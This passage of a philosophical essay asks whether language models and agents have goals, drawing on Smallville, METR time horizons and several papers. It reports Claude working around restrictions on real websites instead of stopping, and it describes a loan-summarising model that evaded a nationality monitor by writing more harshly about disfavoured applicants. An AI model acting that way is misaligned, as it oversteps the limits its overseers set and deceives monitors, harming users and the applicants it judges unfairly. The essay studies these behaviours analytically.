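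The case also helps to distinguish the possible holders of the desire. The same network served all 25 residents, whose aims differed, so it would be odd to say that the network wanted the party. It is more natural to attribute the desire to the program together with its file, or to the resident as a character the program maintains. A sentence in a file has no desires on its own, just as a shopping list on a fridge has none. But the list has no effect until someone who wants the shopping reads it, while in Smallville the file and the network together produce the invitations without any such person.

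### A day's work without supervision

Agents have since moved from simulated towns to real work. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their progress by a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. According to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

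These figures tell us something about how agents succeed. Suppose that a long task takes 1,000 steps and that a single uncorrected mistake ruins it. To finish half the time, the model would have to get each step right with a probability of

0.5^(1/1000) ≈ 0.9993

It is more plausible that the model makes mistakes and repairs them. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes coding agents that divide an objective into parts, write code in several files, run tests and revise the plan when something fails. This is a good example of the persistence that Nagel took as a mark of goal-directed systems, and it is far more varied than the cart's.

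Goldstein and Levinstein nevertheless list reasons for caution. The user sets the objective, each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, and according to the philosopher Raphaël Millière, current training produces shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. The lack of memory seems the least important of these reasons. An agent can want to repair a program today without remembering it tomorrow, as a patient with amnesia can want a glass of water. Some agents also keep notes between sessions, as Smallville's residents did.

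### Getting round a restriction

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

A natural explanation for this is that Claude has a goal, which is to finish the assigned task. A system organised to finish a task will treat an obstacle as something to get past unless it gives enough weight to the reason the obstacle is there. This explanation doesn't require Claude to resent restrictions or have a secret project.

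Habit could also explain it. Developers reward models for finishing tasks, and many obstacles in training are faults that a good engineer would work around. A network might therefore learn to try another way whenever something blocks it, whether or not the result still matters. A third possibility is that the model mistook a deliberate restriction for a fault, or a real website for part of a test. In that case, it was pursuing an ordinary goal with a false belief about its situation.

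Claude's working around restrictions fits all three explanations, but researchers could try to distinguish them. They could run a devaluation test, in which an agent meets a harmless restriction in a closed test environment and is then told that nobody needs the result any more. If it kept looking for a way around the restriction, habit would be the likelier explanation. Researchers could also tell some copies of the agent plainly that the restriction is deliberate. If those copies stopped and the others didn't, the cause was probably a mistaken belief.

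### Two unknowns and one action

We usually infer what someone wants from their actions and beliefs, or what they believe from their actions and desires. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that we can start with reasonable guesses about animals' drives, such as feeding and fleeing. With a language model, we know neither what it wants, if anything, nor what it believes, and we can't infer both from one action.

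An airline's chatbot might tell a customer that no cheap seats are left when some are. It may believe this and want to help, or it may know better and want to sell an expensive seat. It may also be playing the pushy salesman its instructions seem to describe, without aiming to make anyone believe anything. The customer would read the same sentence in all three cases.

Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor missed. It may have planned to conceal its reasons, or it may have acquired a reflex to write more harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely because the training was so narrow, but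 they say only further investigation could tell.

Smith and colleagues compare such cases with a dog that whines at the door as if it needs to go out, then plays in the garden. We can test whether the dog means to mislead its owner by seeing whether it gives up when the owner is clearly sceptical. The equivalent experiment on a language model is easy to run but hard to interpret. If researchers change the story in the prompt, the model's beliefs may change, or it may just be playing a role. The problem is worse in conversation, where all the model's actions are statements. Smith and colleagues therefore find agents more promising to study, because their actions can contradict what they say.

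They also doubt that there is always a precise answer. Someone who has left a keycard at home may believe that it is at home without believing that it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. Beliefs can thus be as indefinite as wants, but this vagueness is much milder than not knowing whether the chatbot means to help the customer or cheat them.

### Disagreements about the word

Even if philosophers agreed on all the experimental results, they would still disagree about whether language models have goals, because they set different conditions for having one. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) apply interpretationism to language models. They judge an explanation of behaviour by whether it is accurate, makes predictions in many different circumstances, and is easy to use.

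Saying that an apple wants to fall is easy but predicts little, because we can't tell independently when an apple has this want. Saying that a friend wants coffee predicts that the friend will go to a café, won't want a fifth cup and may want one again tomorrow. Atomic physics would be more accurate, but nobody could use it to predict what the friend will do. Lederman and Mahowald think that language models are more like the friend. If we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it will say that Lu teaches, does research and reads French. We can predict these answers far more easily by attributing a belief about Lu to the model than by working from its billions of weights.

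Most of Lederman and Mahowald's examples concern beliefs, but one involves an intention. They asked GPT-4 to pick a real historical figure and invent a new name for that person. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", whose life matched Robespierre's. A photocopier can pass on the names in a book, but on a standard theory, giving someone a new name requires an intention to refer to that person. If the new name refers to Robespierre, either the model had such an intention or the theory needs changing. They count this as some evidence that the model has intentions, but acknowledge that one could instead deny that the new name refers to anyone.

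Unlike realists about representation, interpretationists can attribute a goal to a network before anyone finds one inside it. The two sides can therefore disagree about whether a coding agent has goals even if they predict the same behaviour from it. Some theories of desire set stricter conditions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention one on which a desire is a disposition to feel pleasure, which would rule out any system that feels nothing. Another defines desire by the detailed workings of human minds, and might exclude Smallville's residents because they are organised so differently.

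In *What Are Large Language Models Doing?* (2024), Keith Frankish attributes to chatbots the goal of making good moves in what he calls the chat game, just as a chess computer tries to make good moves in chess. On this view, when a chatbot writes that it longs to see the sea, it is making a suitable move and has no interest in the sea. This account fits the twenty-questions example well but fits agents less well, because an agent that books a train ticket does more than continue a conversation.

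Readers can easily mistake a remark about words for the "just weighted sums" objection, as some did with Shanahan. He had written that a bare-bones language model doesn't really know anything because all it does is predict sequences, and they took him to mean that chatbots are *just* predictors and so can't have beliefs. In his 2024 note he rejects that view and says he was asking when it is appropriate to use the word "belief". He thinks the word originally applied to creatures that can go and look. A person asked whether a pot is full of water can check, while a simple chatbot can't. He thinks the need for caution lessens as engineers add images, tools and robotic bodies. The same gradual approach suits the word "goal", which seems more apt for an agent that checks whether its code works than for a program that only answers.

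Grzankowski and colleagues look for common ground in what they call modest inflationism. They treat the common practice of attributing beliefs and desires to chatbots as a reasonable starting point that evidence can overturn, as it does for ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s. They limit the attribution to simple states, such as a desire understood as an internal state that represents something and plays the right part in causing behaviour. They are much more cautious about conscious experience. An opponent may reply that such a desire isn't what people mean by wanting. Grzankowski and colleagues concede that human desire may involve more, but hold that the simpler state would still be a genuine mental state. The two sides may then agree on every fact about the model.

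### Disagreements about the evidence

Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on a definition of goals. Cappelen and Dever hold that language models are full agents, with beliefs, plans and goals. Users see ChatGPT answer their questions, and Cappelen and Dever argue that answering is an action and that actions are good evidence of goals. They insist that they are treating behaviour as evidence of goals, not as the definition. If we find Jones standing over a body with a knife, we have strong evidence that Jones is the murderer, even though an innocent person could be standing there. In the same way, they say, being able to imagine a mindless machine that behaves like us doesn't weaken the evidence from real machines.

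They respond to the objection that a model's goals are only its trainers' goals by arguing that parents instil interests in their children, and those interests are still the children's. They add that ChatGPT can choose whether to play a chess position to win or to lose, and then play accordingly.

Cappelen and Dever's argument depends on how reliably people detect minds. They think we almost never go wrong, but nearly all of Heider and Simmel's viewers described moving triangles as living beings. Developers train chatbots on human writing and then reward them for answers that people like, so a chatbot would probably sound like someone with goals whether or not it had any. This makes sounding that way weaker evidence of having goals. Cappelen and Dever also quote a list of wants that Claude gave when they asked for one, but role play undermines this kind of evidence most.

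Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models represent the world. For example, a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello came to encode the state of the board so clearly that probes misclassified a square just 1.7% of the time. But a model could represent the board perfectly without caring who wins. Beliefs and desires also require steady dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein consider it an open question whether language models have them.

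Goldstein and Levinstein worry mainly about instability, since a small change in a prompt's wording can produce quite different behaviour. They suggest two possible answers. Each conversation might involve a different agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. Or a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the varied behaviour. With enough ingenuity, we can describe almost any reply as an attempt to please, so we can test the second answer only if we say in advance what would please a particular user, as Marks and colleagues did for their invented reward models. Goldstein and Levinstein propose measuring how much a model's strategy in a game changes when researchers reword the prompt.

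Not every failure is evidence that a system lacks a goal. Grzankowski and colleagues give the example of language models that miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". The models received the word in a few chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", so the mistake was more like a failure of perception than of reasoning. An agent that fails to find the cheapest ticket may likewise have misread the page. There would be evidence against the goal if, for example, the agent saw a cheaper ticket, raised no objection to it and bought the more expensive one.

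### Goals that undo each other

Shea requires that a system's goals not keep defeating one another, so instability bears on whether the system is an agent at all. An agent told to keep a greenhouse warm and to save electricity might follow each instruction in turn. It would switch the heater on, notice the cost, switch it off, notice the cold and start again. Representations of both goals guide its actions, but it achieves neither. An agent that keeps the greenhouse at 15 degrees has found a way to trade off the two goals.

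Language-model agents are vulnerable to this problem because their behaviour has so many sources. Goldstein and Levinstein list the original training text, later training, the developer's standing instructions and the user's request, with no clear ranking among them. Such an agent could resolve conflicts between its aims differently each time.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested whether language models rank outcomes consistently by asking them to choose between many pairs. If a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, no single scale can represent its choices. They found that larger models' choices fitted a single scale better than those of smaller models. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that the preferences models express can change with the format of the question. Both studies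 tested models' stated choices, which may not match what they do during a long task.

A 1,000-step task is a better test of coherence, because an agent that kept undoing its own work would rarely finish. The success that METR reports therefore suggests a fair degree of coherence within a single task. The workarounds that Anthropic reported raise doubts about coherence when finishing the task conflicts with respecting a restriction. If Claude resolved such conflicts the same way whenever the stakes were similar, it would be coherent, though not in the way its developers wanted. But if slight changes in wording changed its choice, Shea would have reason to call it less of an agent.

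Coherence comes in degrees, so this kind of evidence could show that a system is more or less of an agent without ever settling whether it is one. Everyone in these disputes accepts that language models compute weighted sums, and none of their disagreements depends on that fact alone.
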